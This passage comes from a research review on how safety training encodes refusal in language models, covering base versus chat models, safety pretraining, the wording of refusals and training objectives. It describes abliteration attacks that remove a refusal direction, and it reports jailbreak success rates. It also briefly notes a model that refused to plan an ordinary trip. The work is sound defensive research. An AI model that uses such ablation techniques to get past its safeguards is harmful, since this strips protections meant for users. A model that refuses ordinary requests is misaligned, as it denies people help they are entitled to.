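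Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison for Llama 2 7B in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*. They treated each example's gradient as one long vector and stacked the vectors from 1,200 examples of each kind. This measures how much the examples resemble one another, so the limit from the number of tokens does not apply. Gradients for harmful prompts paired with refusals were similar to one another and concentrated in a few directions, while those for benign prompts were more dispersed.

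The comparison shows that ordinary gradients need not be as low-rank as safety gradients, but the two sets of prompts differ in more than safety. The benign prompts came from a general collection of conversations and a test of common misconceptions, so their answers varied. A narrower ordinary task with repetitive answers, such as labeling reviews as positive or negative, would be a fairer test of whether safety is special, because its gradients might be just as concentrated as those for refusals.

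Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that both the prompts and the answers contribute to the similarity between gradients. They paired harmless prompts that look risky with either helpful answers or refusals. The resulting gradients were closer to those of harmful prompts when the answers were refusals. But even with helpful answers, the risky-looking prompts gave gradients closer to the harmful ones than ordinary benign prompts did. Varying only the wording of refusals would therefore remove only part of the similarity.

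In three other models, a small subspace extracted from harmful examples captured 82% to 89% of the energy of the average gradient on new harmful prompts. Averaging cancels differences between examples, so individual gradients may be considerably more spread out.

Both teams measured gradients in models that had already been through safety training. A small update may be enough to restore a refusal mechanism that harmful fine-tuning has only weakened, whereas building one in a base model could take more directions. The gradient directions are also not directly comparable with refusal directions, because gradients change weights and refusal directions are in activations. A rank-20 update to one weight matrix can change its output along up to 20 directions, and a model has many such matrices. Low-rank updates are therefore compatible with a single refusal direction but do not imply one.

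### How far the arguments support inevitability

None of these arguments shows that every kind of training would lead to a single refusal direction. The results on linear concepts and on weight penalties come closest, because they do not depend on how refusals are worded. But the results on linear concepts do not establish how many concepts a model uses to decide whether to refuse, and the results on weight penalties apply only to training that includes such a penalty. Chen and colleagues, for example, ran their safety training without one.

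The other arguments depend on choices that developers make. Harmful prompts form one class only if the training data give them similar answers, and early gradients point the same way only if those answers begin similarly. The lack of reward for a second route comes from the loss. The argument from learning order doesn't depend on how the answers are worded or on a weight penalty, but it requires one route to be easier to learn than the others. For refusal, that depends largely on what the base model has already learned.

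The arguments also don't show that the task requires a compact encoding, since the models with activations (6, 0) and (3, 3) achieve the same loss on the same task.

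## What pretraining contributes before any safety fine-tuning

Researchers have compared base models with the chat models built from them to find out whether the refusal direction exists before safety training. Others have added safety material to pretraining, which might give refusal a broader basis than a short round of fine-tuning can.

### Refusal directions before and after post-training

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) studied the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and two models trained from it. One is Meta's Instruct version, which went through full post-training (everything after pretraining, including safety fine-tuning). The other is a Tulu model that went through only supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

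They first looked at truthfulness, taking its direction in each model to be the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements. These directions were very similar across the three models. A probe built from the base model's activations classified statements in the Instruct model about as accurately as the Instruct model's own probe, with a gap of less than 4 percentage points on each of six datasets. Steering the Instruct model with the base model's direction also worked nearly as well as steering it with its own.

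Refusal was different. The researchers selected a refusal direction for each model much as Arditi and colleagues had done, and the base model's direction had very low cosine similarity with the other two. They then tried the directions on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests:

| Model tested | Direction taken from | Harmful requests refused after ablation | Harmless requests refused after addition |
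|---|---|---|---|
| Base | No intervention | 21% | 1% |
| Base | Base | 17% | 59% |
| SFT | No intervention | 99% | 1% |
| SFT | SFT | 79% | 100% |
| SFT | Base | 99% | 85% |
| Instruct | No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct | Instruct | 1% | 100% |
| Instruct | SFT | 36% | 98% |
| Instruct | Base | 95% | 8% |

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's direction transfers poorly. That is clearly true of the Instruct model. The evidence is weaker for the SFT model, because adding the base direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests. Ablating the base direction had no effect on the SFT model, but ablating the model's own direction had little effect either. The SFT model may refuse through several mechanisms, or the estimate of its direction may be poor.

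The SFT direction worked better on the Instruct model than on the model it came from. Meta did not build the Instruct model from the Tulu one, so two separate rounds of post-training produced related directions. The shared base model or similar refusal data could explain this. As with the OLMo 2 checkpoints that Labunets compared, too much differs between the models to tell which.

The prompts may also partly explain the contrast with truthfulness. For truthfulness, four worked examples in each prompt led every model to answer "TRUE" or "FALSE", so all three were doing the same task. For refusal, the Instruct model refused nearly all the harmful requests, but the base model refused about a fifth. The base model's difference in means therefore comes mostly from requests it would not have refused.

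### Base models that already refuse

Base models sometimes refuse harmful requests without any safety fine-tuning. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B 100 harmful requests, each formatted as a conversation with an assistant. The base models refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for the matching chat models. Kissane and colleagues also report that both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random.

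Adding the refusal direction from the Qwen and Gemma chat models to their base models made the base models refuse more, and ablating it removed nearly all their refusals. Kissane and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning strengthens an existing mechanism.

This seems to contradict Du and colleagues, who also report poor transfer in Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B. But they moved directions from base to chat models, while the successful transfers went from chat to base. A two-dimensional example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a base model and its chat version both refuse when the second coordinate exceeds 3, and both represent harmless requests at (0, 0). Harmful requests are at (4, 0.5) in the base model and at (1, 5) in the chat model, so the two difference-in-means directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3.

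Adding the chat direction to a harmless request in the base model gives (1, 5), and the base model refuses. Adding the base direction in the chat model gives (4, 0.5), and the chat model complies. Ablating the base direction from a harmful request in the chat model leaves the second coordinate at 4.8, so the chat model still refuses. Poor transfer from base to chat therefore doesn't prove that fine-tuning created a new mechanism. Fine-tuning may instead have taught the model to activate an old one. (The studies also steered differently: Kissane and colleagues tuned the strength of the added direction, while Du and colleagues added it once at its natural length.)

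A more serious objection is that the web now contains many chatbot refusals, so a recent base model may have learned to refuse by imitating them. In that case, pretraining would include a diluted form of safety fine-tuning. Commenters on Kissane and colleagues' post suggest two other possibilities. Qwen 2's developers used earlier Qwen models to write some of its pretraining data and added instruction examples, and the same may be true of Qwen 1.5. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, which may have removed many examples of people complying with harmful requests.

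LLaMA 1 is the best test of the objection that base models learn to refuse from chatbot transcripts, because Meta pretrained it on text from before ChatGPT's release. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, so refusal does not require such transcripts. One commenter also got refusals from Pythia 12B, an open model trained on a known collection of older text. Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests with a plain template and all of them when a system prompt described a helpful and polite assistant. Apparently base models can predict that an assistant will decline, and how often they do so depends on how the prompt describes the assistant.

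But LLaMA 1's refusals were different in kind. Many were short and blunt, and steering the model with its own direction often produced claims that it did not understand the request or did not know how to help. Ablation did not remove its refusals. In Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 1, ablation worked when the direction came from Vicuna's own activations but not when it came from LLaMA 1's.

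Contamination is not needed to explain why base models refuse, but it might explain why their refusal behavior is low-dimensional. The two base models with an effective single direction were both trained after ChatGPT's release, while LLaMA 1, trained before it, had no such direction. The evidence is limited because LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model that sometimes just repeated the instruction.

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, searched base models for circuits, meaning small sets of MLP neurons that can produce refusals by themselves. They kept the weights fixed and optimized an on-off switch for each neuron, so that the model would refuse with only the selected neurons active and comply with only the remaining ones active. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the circuits contained less than 1% of the neurons. Silencing the circuit raised the attack success rate on HarmBench from 48%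 to 91% in base Llama and from 33% to 89% in base Qwen. Silencing the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect.

Repeated searches at the same checkpoint found circuits that shared only 26% of their neurons, which Yu and colleagues interpret as redundancy. But silencing just one circuit eliminated nearly all refusals, so the others did not serve as backups. Different sets of neurons could all write to the same direction. The search could also have assembled some of this behavior rather than found it, because it selected neurons for their ability to produce refusals.

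### An inherited concept and a later response

Pretraining could give a model a concept of harm, a tendency to refuse, or both. Some base models clearly have the tendency to refuse. Pretraining probably also produces a concept of harm, since distinguishing a crime report from a recipe helps a model predict web text. Chat models have separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, so safety training could keep the harmfulness direction and add or move the refusal direction.

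The results from Llama 3.1 fit this account only partly. Adding the base model's own direction made it refuse harmless requests, so that direction already had some connection to refusal. The connection appears to survive in the SFT model, where adding the same direction caused even more refusals, but in the Instruct model it had almost no effect. If the base direction represented harm and the Instruct model still used the same representation, adding it should have caused refusals, as the harmfulness direction did in the chat models that Zhao and colleagues studied. Full post-training may have changed how the model represents harm, or the base direction may never have been a good estimate of harm, because Du and colleagues chose it for its effect on refusal.

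Even if a model inherited its entire concept of harm from pretraining, that would not explain why refusal is compact, because the model could represent harm along many directions and connect them all to a single refusal direction. Results from LLaMA 1 and Vicuna suggest that fine-tuning makes this connection, since ablating one direction worked only after fine-tuning. Confirming this would require tracking the representations of harm and refusal through training, using the same prompts and token positions throughout.

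### Putting safety into pretraining

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue that fine-tuning comes too late, because a model has already absorbed unsafe patterns by then. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on up to 600 billion tokens and changed the data in several ways. Language models and a trained classifier scored web documents for risk, from 0 for safe text to 5. What happened to a document depended on its score:

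- **Filtering** kept text with a score of 0 unchanged.
- **Rephrasing** turned text with scores of 1 to 3 into material that explains the risks, in formats such as classroom lectures and podcasts.
- **Refusal examples** replaced text with scores of 4 and 5. A language model converted each document into a dialogue in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other declines and explains why. The speakers often had personal names or occupations instead of "User" and "Assistant".
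- **Moral education** rewrote those dialogues as articles.
- **Harmfulness tags** marked unsafe text with a special token, inserted at random in 5% of positions. When the model writes an answer, a search procedure can then discard drafts that seem likely to lead to the tag.

All the models then received instruction tuning that included safety examples, after which they nearly always refused harmful requests. Differences emerged after the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary math problems, which can erode safety behavior. The attack success rate was 38.8% for the model pretrained on raw web text and 43.8% for the one pretrained only on safe text. Adding rephrased text to the safe text lowered the rate to 33.6%. It was 25.1% with refusal examples added, 20.0% with moral education added, and about 8% with tags as well.

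The safe-text result suggests that a model needs some exposure to harmful material to learn how to respond to it. Tags were also far less effective when the researchers introduced them only during instruction tuning, which left the rate at about 30%. However, durability under fine-tuning is weak evidence about dimension, because a single direction could be durable if further training rarely disturbed the weights that produce it.

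Later work confirms that the safety gains persist through fine-tuning but finds larger drawbacks. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average attack success rate of 0.8% for the safety-pretrained model after math fine-tuning, compared with 14.2% for SmolLM2, a standard model of the same size and design. But the safety-pretrained model averaged only 27.4% on four capability tests, while SmolLM2 averaged 48.0%. SmolLM2 comes from a separate training run, so the safety data may not account for the whole gap. Maini and colleagues found no increase in refusals of harmless requests, but *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that their model declined to plan a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style.

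### Whether safety pretraining spreads the encoding

*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) tested the released models from each stage by removing one direction from their activations. Each model responded to 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts with and without the removal, and GPT-5 judged whether each response was a refusal.

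| Pretraining data | Refusals of harmful prompts after removal |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | Fell |
| Safe text only | Fell |
| Safe and rephrased text | Fell substantially, from the highest starting level |
| Safe and rephrased text, with refusal examples | Fell less |
| Safe and rephrased text, with tags | Fell slightly |
| All of these | Fell least |

The researchers conclude that training on refusals alone is the most fragile approach and that combining ingredients spreads safety cues across the model's representations. But no model was pretrained with refusal examples as its only safety ingredient. The closest case is the model pretrained on raw web text, which learned to refuse only through instruction tuning and did lose refusals. Refusal examples appeared to help when they were part of pretraining.

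The claim about spread is inferred from robustness, because Agnihotri and colleagues did not measure how many directions any of the models used. A model can also keep refusing because they removed the wrong direction, and their description of the method makes this a real concern. They subtracted the harmful prompts' average activation from each harmful activation and the harmless prompts' average from each harmless one, then pooled the results and took the direction of greatest variation.

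That subtraction removes the difference between the groups. In the earlier example, the harmless prompts were at (0, 1) and (2, 1) and the harmful ones at (3, 5) and (5, 5). Subtracting each group's average leaves (−1, 0) and (1, 0) in both groups, so the direction of greatest variation is (1, 0). Removing that direction from the original activations leaves a second coordinate of 1 for harmless prompts and 5 for harmful ones, so later layers can still easily distinguish the two groups.

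The removal did reduce refusals in several models, so the code may differ from the description, or the variation within groups may have overlapped with the refusal direction. But it had no effect on Qwen3 14B. Yamaguchi and colleagues had removed most refusals in the smaller Qwen3-8B by ablating a difference in means, so the choice of direction probably explains the failure on the larger model. It could also explain the results for the safety-pretrained models. The comparison also has no error bars, and only the models with tags were instruction-tuned on tagged examples.

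Tags might even make the encoding of harm more compact, because the model has to predict the same token after every kind of harmful text. This is similar to the repeated first word that Labunets identifies as the cause of compact refusals. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when the safety data entered pretraining and trained linear probes to separate safe from unsafe text. The probes worked best when the data entered at the start and included tags, so a single direction separates the two kinds of text well in those models. Other directions may carry the same information, but the probes provide no evidence that they do.

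### Models that look alike but react differently

Pretraining can also leave differences that don't show in a model's behavior after SFT. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) started from a checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B that had seen 49 billion tokens and continued pretraining in six branches of 500 million tokens each. Each branch used either general web text, differently filtered web text, discussions of values and AI behavior, safety text, mathematics, or synthetic educational text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques of those answers. All branches then went through the same SFT, which included refusal examples, and the same DPO on preference data that did not target safety.

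After SFT, the web branch refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety branch 88.2%. DPO then reduced refusals by 32.2 percentage points in the web branch but only 24.0 in the safety branch. On one benchmark, the losses were 51.9 and 35.7 points. (The match after SFT was not perfect. A joint test of the six branches gave an F statistic of 3.3, just past the usual 5% threshold for six groups of three runs, but after DPO it was 16.4.)

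The result does not depend on DPO. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro also trained both branches to find greatest common divisors, using reinforcement learning instead. The branches learned the task equally well, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 points in the safety branch. The order of the pretraining data also mattered. Among branches trained on the same safety text and filtered web text, those trained on the safety text last kept much more of their refusal than those trained on it first.

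Imitating refusals probably doesn't explain the effect, because the text about values contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text but gave no consistent protection. However, the safety branch also refused more harmless requests, and its advantage shrank to about half a point when the researchers branched from a checkpoint that had seen 4 trillion tokens.

These branches resemble the two theoretical models with activations (6, 0) and (3, 3), which had the same loss but were affected differently by ablation. However, the branches were tested with further training rather than ablation, and Lu, Tang and Cavallaro did not count directions. In a check of one pair of runs, DPO changed the weights of both branches by nearly the same relative amount, and projections onto a refusal direction did not cleanly separate them. The safety branch could have a second route to refusal, or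 the same single route in a form that DPO disturbs less. Ablating each branch's refusal direction before DPO would help distinguish these possibilities.

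## Experiments that vary the wording of refusals

The pretraining experiments changed much of the pretraining data, so it is hard to tell which change mattered. Researchers can isolate the wording of refusals more easily by keeping the prompts fixed and changing only the answers. Of the rival explanations, only the one based on uniform refusals predicts that more varied wording will produce more directions.

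Refusals in training data are repetitive. In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared three collections of safety answers with one of ordinary answers, each containing about 100,000. They measured the share of two-token and three-token sequences that were distinct, so a lower share means more repetition.

| Answers | Distinct two-token sequences | Distinct three-token sequences |
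|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak (safety) | 4.8% | 40.8% |
| WildGuardMix (safety) | 15.2% | 54.1% |
| Tülu 3 (safety) | 10.3% | 31.2% |
| Tülu 3 (ordinary) | 20.5% | 71.6% |

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on mixtures with increasing amounts of safety data and report that its activations became concentrated along fewer components. But the figures they give for each mixture measure how far one component turned, which doesn't show how many components there were. Adding safety data also changes both the prompts and the wording of the responses.

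### Why a shared first word gives a shared direction

Labunets derives a link between wording and directions from the last step of a transformer. Each token k in the vocabulary has a vector w_k, which is a column of a matrix W. The model gives token k the score w_k · h + b_k, where h is the final activation and b_k is a constant. It then converts the scores into probabilities p. If the example refusal starts with token r, the loss on that token is −log p_r.

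The derivative of this loss with respect to a token's score is p_k for every wrong token and p_r − 1 for the right one. As a vector, this is p − e_r, where e_r has a 1 in position r and zeros elsewhere. The activation affects each score through w_k, so the gradient with respect to the activation is

W(p − e_r) = Wp − w_r.

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it pushes the activation toward w_r, the vector for the refusal's first token, and away from Wp, the average of all token vectors weighted by the model's current predictions. If every refusal starts with "I", training pushes the activation for every harmful prompt toward the same vector.

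For example, suppose the vocabulary consists of "I", "No" and "Sure", whose vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The model gives these words probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 on one harmful prompt and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 on another. If both refusals start with "I", the pushes are (0.9, −0.1, −0.8) and (0.8, −0.2, −0.6). Their cosine similarity is 0.99, and a matrix with these two rows has a stable rank of about 1.00. If the second refusal starts with "No" instead, its push is (−0.2, 0.8, −0.6). The cosine similarity falls to 0.18 and the stable rank rises to 1.61.

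Labunets also proves a lemma about the targets alone. If the vectors e_r for N refusals are the rows of a matrix, its stable rank is one over the frequency of the most common first token. Each row has a single 1, in the column of its refusal's first token, so columns for different tokens are perpendicular. The squared singular values are therefore the squared lengths of the columns, which equal the number of refusals that start with each token. These counts add up to N, so the stable rank is N divided by the largest count.

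| First words of the refusals | Stable rank of the targets |
|---|---|
| All "I" | 1 |
| Four words, 25% each | 4 |
| One word at 70%, three at 10% each | 1.43 |
| One word at 70%, thirty at 1% each | 1.43 |

Adding many rare openings to a dataset in which most refusals start with "I" would therefore hardly change the result, and variety later in the answer has no effect. Joad and colleagues note that models refuse in different styles, but refusals in different styles can start with the same word. The first word also has a disproportionate effect because safety training mostly changes the early tokens.

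### From targets to middle layers

The lemma describes the training targets, while the refusal direction lies in the activations of the middle layers. The term Wp could weaken the link between them, because it can shift all prompts in the same way no matter how varied their targets are.

Labunets measured how the number of refusal phrases affects the stable rank of the gradients in OLMo 2 1B Instruct, using 80 harmful prompts that the model refuses with an answer starting with "I". Labunets paired the prompts with refusals drawn from a pool of 1 to 16 short phrases, each with a different first token, and computed the gradients without training the model. The stable rank rose with the number of phrases, but at the last layer it soon leveled off.

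A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the model is nearly certain to start with "I" on every prompt, and the targets are m other words in equal numbers. Each push is then w_r − w_I. If all the token vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the stable rank of the pushes is 2m/(m + 1), which is 1 for one word, 1.6 for four and 1.88 for sixteen. It stays below 2 because every push includes the same movement away from "I". If the model instead spread its predictions over many words, Wp would be short and the stable rank would be close to m. Varied refusals might therefore have more effect on a model that has not yet learned a stock opening.

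The other possible weakness is the path back through the layers. Labunets proves that multiplying by an invertible matrix changes the stable rank by at most a factor of κ², where κ is the ratio of the matrix's largest stretch to its smallest. This bound has little practical use. If κ were 2 in each of eight layers, the stable rank could change by a factor of about 65,000. The bound also assumes that a layer applies the same matrix to every prompt, which transformers don't do because attention depends on the prompt.

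The measured stable rank of the gradients was 1.9 to 2.5 times as high at layer 7 as at the last layer, depending on the number of phrases. Variety in the targets therefore reaches the layers where ablation is most effective.

### Whether training updates match the refusal direction

Training changes activations only indirectly, by changing weights, so an activation can move differently from the push in the derivation. To measure the actual movement, Labunets took one tiny training step on the first token of a single answer, recorded how the prompt's activation at that position changed, and restored the original weights before the next prompt. Labunets then compared these changes with the refusal activations, each of which is a harmful prompt's activation minus the average activation for harmless prompts.

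Across seven sets of harmful prompts, the changes and the refusal activations had similar stable ranks, between about 1 and 3. Each matrix had 60 rows, so the small number of prompts does not explain the low values. The average change pointed toward refusal, but it pointed in roughly the opposite direction when the targets were compliant answers or random English words.

The derivation explains why random words have a consistent effect. After a harmful prompt, the model already predicts "I", so Wp is close to the vector for "I", and training on almost any other word pushes the activation away from that vector.

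The main axis of the changes only partly matched the refusal direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.56 at layer 7. Labunets also subtracted the averages and compared the remaining directions. At the last layer, these overlapped more when the targets were refusals than when they were other text. At layer 7, the overlap was lower and depended more on the set of prompts than on the kind of answer, so the prompts probably influence the smaller directions.

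Labunets concludes that training on the first token explains the refusal direction. The measurements support a weaker claim, because they come from a model that has already learned to refuse. A training step that makes refusal more likely will tend to move activations along the direction that controls refusal, regardless of how that direction arose. The conclusion would be more convincing if activation changes computed in the base model predicted the direction that appears after safety training.

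The released OLMo 2 checkpoints show roughly when the direction appears. Labunets estimated a direction in each checkpoint from 60 harmful prompts. The base model seldom refused, and ablating the direction made almost no difference. After SFT, the model refused nearly all the prompts, and ablation removed some of those refusals. Ablation removed considerably more after DPO and in the later checkpoints.

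The early appearance of the direction is consistent with both the derivation, which covers supervised training on example refusals, and the view that SFT connects refusal to something the base model already had. Labunets acknowledges that this method may have missed a refusal mechanism in the base model. Ablation can only slightly reduce refusals in a model that seldom refuses.

The results from later checkpoints are harder to explain by wording. From SFT onward, the refusal direction changed little and the stable ranks largely overlapped, yet ablating that direction became more effective. Du and colleagues found a similar contrast between the SFT and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. As Labunets acknowledges, stable rank alone therefore does not determine how much a model depends on one direction.

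### Training with one to sixteen openings

Labunets first tested whether the variety of refusal openings was linked to the effects of ablation, without any new training. The test used nine sets of 80 prompts from WildJailbreak, all of which the model refused. The dataset's paired refusals all started with the same word in the least varied set and with 16 different words in the most varied. In the more varied sets, the model's activations had a higher stable rank, and ablation removed slightly fewer refusals and caused somewhat less harmful output.

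This is weak evidence about wording, because the model was the same throughout and only the prompts differed. The model's own refusals also varied much less in their first words than the dataset's did. Prompts that call for differently worded refusals may be more diverse themselves, which would raise the stable rank regardless of how the model learned to refuse.

The fine-tuning experiment avoids this problem. Labunets trained separate copies of OLMo 2 1B Instruct to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions that the model normally answered. Depending on the copy, the training refusals started with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different words, each used about equally often. By the lemma, the targets therefore had stable ranks of 1, 4, 8, 10 and about 13.3. The last two are below 12 and 16 because 40 does not divide evenly by 12 or 16. From each run, Labunets selected the earliest checkpoint that refused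 at least 60% of the questions, so that the comparison started from similar refusal rates.

As the number of openings increased, the stable rank of the refusal activations rose, most clearly in the middle and late layers, and ablating the difference in means removed fewer refusals. In the two runs that Labunets followed throughout training, ablation lowered the refusal rate by up to 55 percentage points with 8 openings and up to 37.5 points with 16.

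This is the most direct evidence that compact refusal is partly an artifact of the training data. The questions were the same in every run, so differences between prompts cannot explain the result. The questions were also harmless, so a concept of harm inherited from pretraining cannot explain it either. Refusal was a yes-or-no decision in every run, so that cannot explain why the stable rank changed.

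But several features of the experiment leave room for other interpretations:

- **The starting model could already refuse.** Refusals with a familiar opening could reuse its existing direction, while unfamiliar openings might force it to learn something separate. In that case, variety would matter because it departs from earlier training. Repeating the experiment on the base model would test this.
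- **The length of training also mattered.** Within a run, the effect of ablation peaked when the model first reached its highest refusal rate and then declined, although the number of openings stayed the same. The runs needed different numbers of steps to reach 60%, and matching their refusal rates does not remove that difference.
- **The set of questions was very small.** A model might memorize 40 questions and their answers, which need not produce the same geometry as a general policy of refusing dangerous requests. Labunets also estimated each direction from the same prompts used to test it, so the results do not show how well a direction works on new ones.
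- **The experiment covers one small model.** OLMo 2 1B is far smaller than most chat models, and Labunets's derivation does not cover preference optimization or reinforcement learning, which most of them also go through.

### Several directions without a backup

A model can keep refusing after its average refusal direction is removed, even if it has no backup mechanism for refusal. Suppose four harmful prompts, each associated with a different refusal opening, have the activations (4, 0, 0, 0), (0, 4, 0, 0), (0, 0, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 4). Harmless prompts are at zero, and the model refuses when any coordinate exceeds 2.

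The difference in means is (1, 1, 1, 1). Ablating it changes the activation of the first prompt from (4, 0, 0, 0) to (3, −1, −1, −1), so the model still refuses that prompt, as it does the other three. The four activations have a stable rank of 4 because each refusal depends entirely on a different coordinate, not because the model has four ways to refuse the same request. Ablating the first axis therefore disables refusal of the first prompt.

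Labunets's results are compatible with this arrangement, because the only intervention was to remove a single vector. They show that varied openings can raise geometric dimension and make that removal less effective. Showing functional redundancy would require finding the directions that produce the refusal of a given prompt, ablating them one at a time, and checking whether the model still refuses it.

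### Longer refusals

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, changed much more than the opening of the refusal. ("Abliteration" means removing a model's refusal direction.) They suspected that short, formulaic refusals produce a concentrated signal, so they trained models on longer ones. GPT-4o wrote answers to about 4,300 harmful prompts. Each answer contains a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal, and a short ethical reason. For example, the answer to a request about forging email addresses starts by explaining what email spoofing is.

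The researchers added about 5,700 ordinary instructions with helpful answers and fine-tuned three chat models on the mixture. For each model, with and without this training, they tried many candidate directions and kept the one whose removal reduced refusal most while leaving at least 70% of answers coherent. They then tested the models on 550 harmful questions. Their refusal scores were as follows:

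| Model | Original, before removal | Original, after removal | Extended refusals, before removal | Extended refusals, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 20.7% | 100% | 92.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 93.1% | 15.1% | 100% | 90.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 93.8% | 13.6% | 100% | 96.7% |

These differences are much larger than the ones Labunets found, and they appear in two model families. (They came with some loss of general ability once the researchers removed the direction.) Abu Shairah and colleagues also trained Qwen 2.5 3B on each part of the answers separately:

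| Part of the answer used in training | Refusal score after removal |
|---|---|
| All three parts | 90.9% |
| Overview only | 81.1% |
| Refusal only | 17.8% |
| Ethical reason only | 86.2% |

The control model, trained only on the refusal sentences, also received extra safety training, but its score was close to the original model's 15.1%. Extra safety training alone therefore does not explain the improvement, so the content or form of the answers must matter.

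### What the refusal scores measure

The overview-only model was scored as refusing 81.1% of harmful questions after the removal, even though its training answers to harmful prompts contained no refusals. The scoring method probably explains this result. Another language model, Qwen 2.5 14B, judged whether each answer was safe or unsafe, and Abu Shairah and colleagues counted safe answers as refusals. A harmless paragraph about email spoofing would therefore count as a refusal.

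The same problem affects the main result. If removing the direction deleted the refusal from an extended answer but left the overview and the ethical reason, the answer would still be safe. Incoherent answers may also count as safe, and after the removal about 11% of the extended Llama 2 model's answers were incoherent. The researchers repeated the scoring with Llama Guard 3, a classifier trained to detect unsafe text, and got scores of 89.3% to 94.6%. But this classifier also judges safety, so its agreement does not show how often the models refused.

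Training a model to respond to harmful prompts with a neutral overview may replace refusal with a different safe behavior, which removing a refusal direction would leave intact. That behavior may be just as good as refusal in practice, but its persistence would not show that refusal itself uses more directions. Counting explicit refusals separately from harmless explanations would show how much of the effect comes from this replacement.

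The candidate directions also came from token positions just before the answer, so they may have missed a direction that still controls refusal by itself in an extended-refusal model. An ordinary model is about to refuse at that point, so its activations there should carry a strong refusal signal, but an extended-refusal model writes an overview first and may not prepare the refusal until several sentences later. Estimating a direction from the tokens just before the refusal sentence would test whether such a direction exists, much as Yamaguchi and colleagues estimated directions from within the chain of thought.

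### Whether extended refusals spread the signal

Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that extended refusals spread the safety signal over multiple dimensions. They measured the distance between the average final activations for harmful and harmless prompts, before and after removing the refusal direction. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the removal reduced this distance by 37.8% in the original model and by 13.4% in the extended-refusal model. They did not count how many directions carry the signal.

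The extended-refusal model still separated the two groups well after the removal, but a single remaining direction could account for that. If the groups' averages differ along a direction that has cosine similarity c with the removed one, the removal leaves √(1 − c²) of the distance between them, ignoring any changes that later layers make in response. A similarity of 0.78 would produce the 37.8% reduction, and a similarity of 0.5 the 13.4% reduction. The smaller reduction could therefore mean that the signal is spread out, or only that the removed direction was less closely aligned with a signal that is still compact.

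Labunets's derivation suggests one reason extended refusals might really use more directions. Answers that begin with an overview tend to start with words about their topic, so their first words vary from prompt to prompt. The refusal-only model, which was almost as vulnerable as the original, lacked this variety if its answers started with stock phrases. But extended refusals are also longer, discuss the request, and decline it later, and any of these differences could matter. Training a model on the same three parts with the refusal first would keep the length and content but restore the uniform opening. If the model then became vulnerable again, the varied opening or the delay before the refusal would be responsible for the protection. Starting every overview-first answer with the same word, and changing nothing else, would then help distinguish between the two.

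Extended refusals also helped in tests that did not remove any direction. On WildJailbreak, the attack success rate fell from 93.8% to 41.0% in Qwen 2.5 3B, but only from 17.8% to 14.0% in Llama 2 7B. When Qwen 2.5 3B was trained further on ordinary instructions, the original model's refusal rate dropped substantially within a few hundred steps, while the extended-refusal version's rate stayed above 90% for more than 1,400 steps. These comparisons did not include the refusal-only model, so the extra safety training could account for some of the improvement.

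## Experiments that vary the training objective

If the training objective causes models to encode refusal in only a few directions, changing only the objective should change the number of directions. A test of this has to hold the prompts, the answers and the starting model constant, and few experiments hold all three constant.

### Three objectives in an artificial language

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) controlled the data by inventing a small artificial language and training minGPT, a small transformer, on it. Each input combines two task tokens with 15 to 25 text tokens. The task tokens stand for instructions such as "design", and the text tokens for what the instruction applies to, such as a bicycle or a bomb. The combination determines whether an input is unsafe, since designing a bomb is dangerous but designing a bicycle or recounting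 the history of bombs is not. Two of the ten task tokens are unsafe with one kind of text, and eight are unsafe with the other.

After teaching the model to follow instructions in this language, the researchers fine-tuned separate copies for safety with SFT, DPO and unlearning. Like SFT, unlearning raises the probability of the preferred output, but it also lowers the probability of the output to avoid.

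All three objectives changed the weights in a similar way. Jain and colleagues subtracted the weights before safety training from the weights after it, using one MLP matrix from each of the last two layers. The difference had a strong effect on unsafe inputs and almost none on safe ones. It also changed the activations in directions nearly perpendicular to anything the original matrix could produce.

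For example, suppose the old matrix turns an input (a, b) into (a, b, 0), and safety training adds 5b to the third coordinate. A safe input at (1, 0) still produces (1, 0, 0), but an unsafe input at (0, 1) now produces (0, 1, 5). Later layers can use the third coordinate to trigger a refusal.

The researchers also scaled the weight change up and down. Scaling it above its original size made the SFT model more resistant to jailbreaks and preserved its performance on safe inputs, which supports the idea that this change produces the safety behavior.

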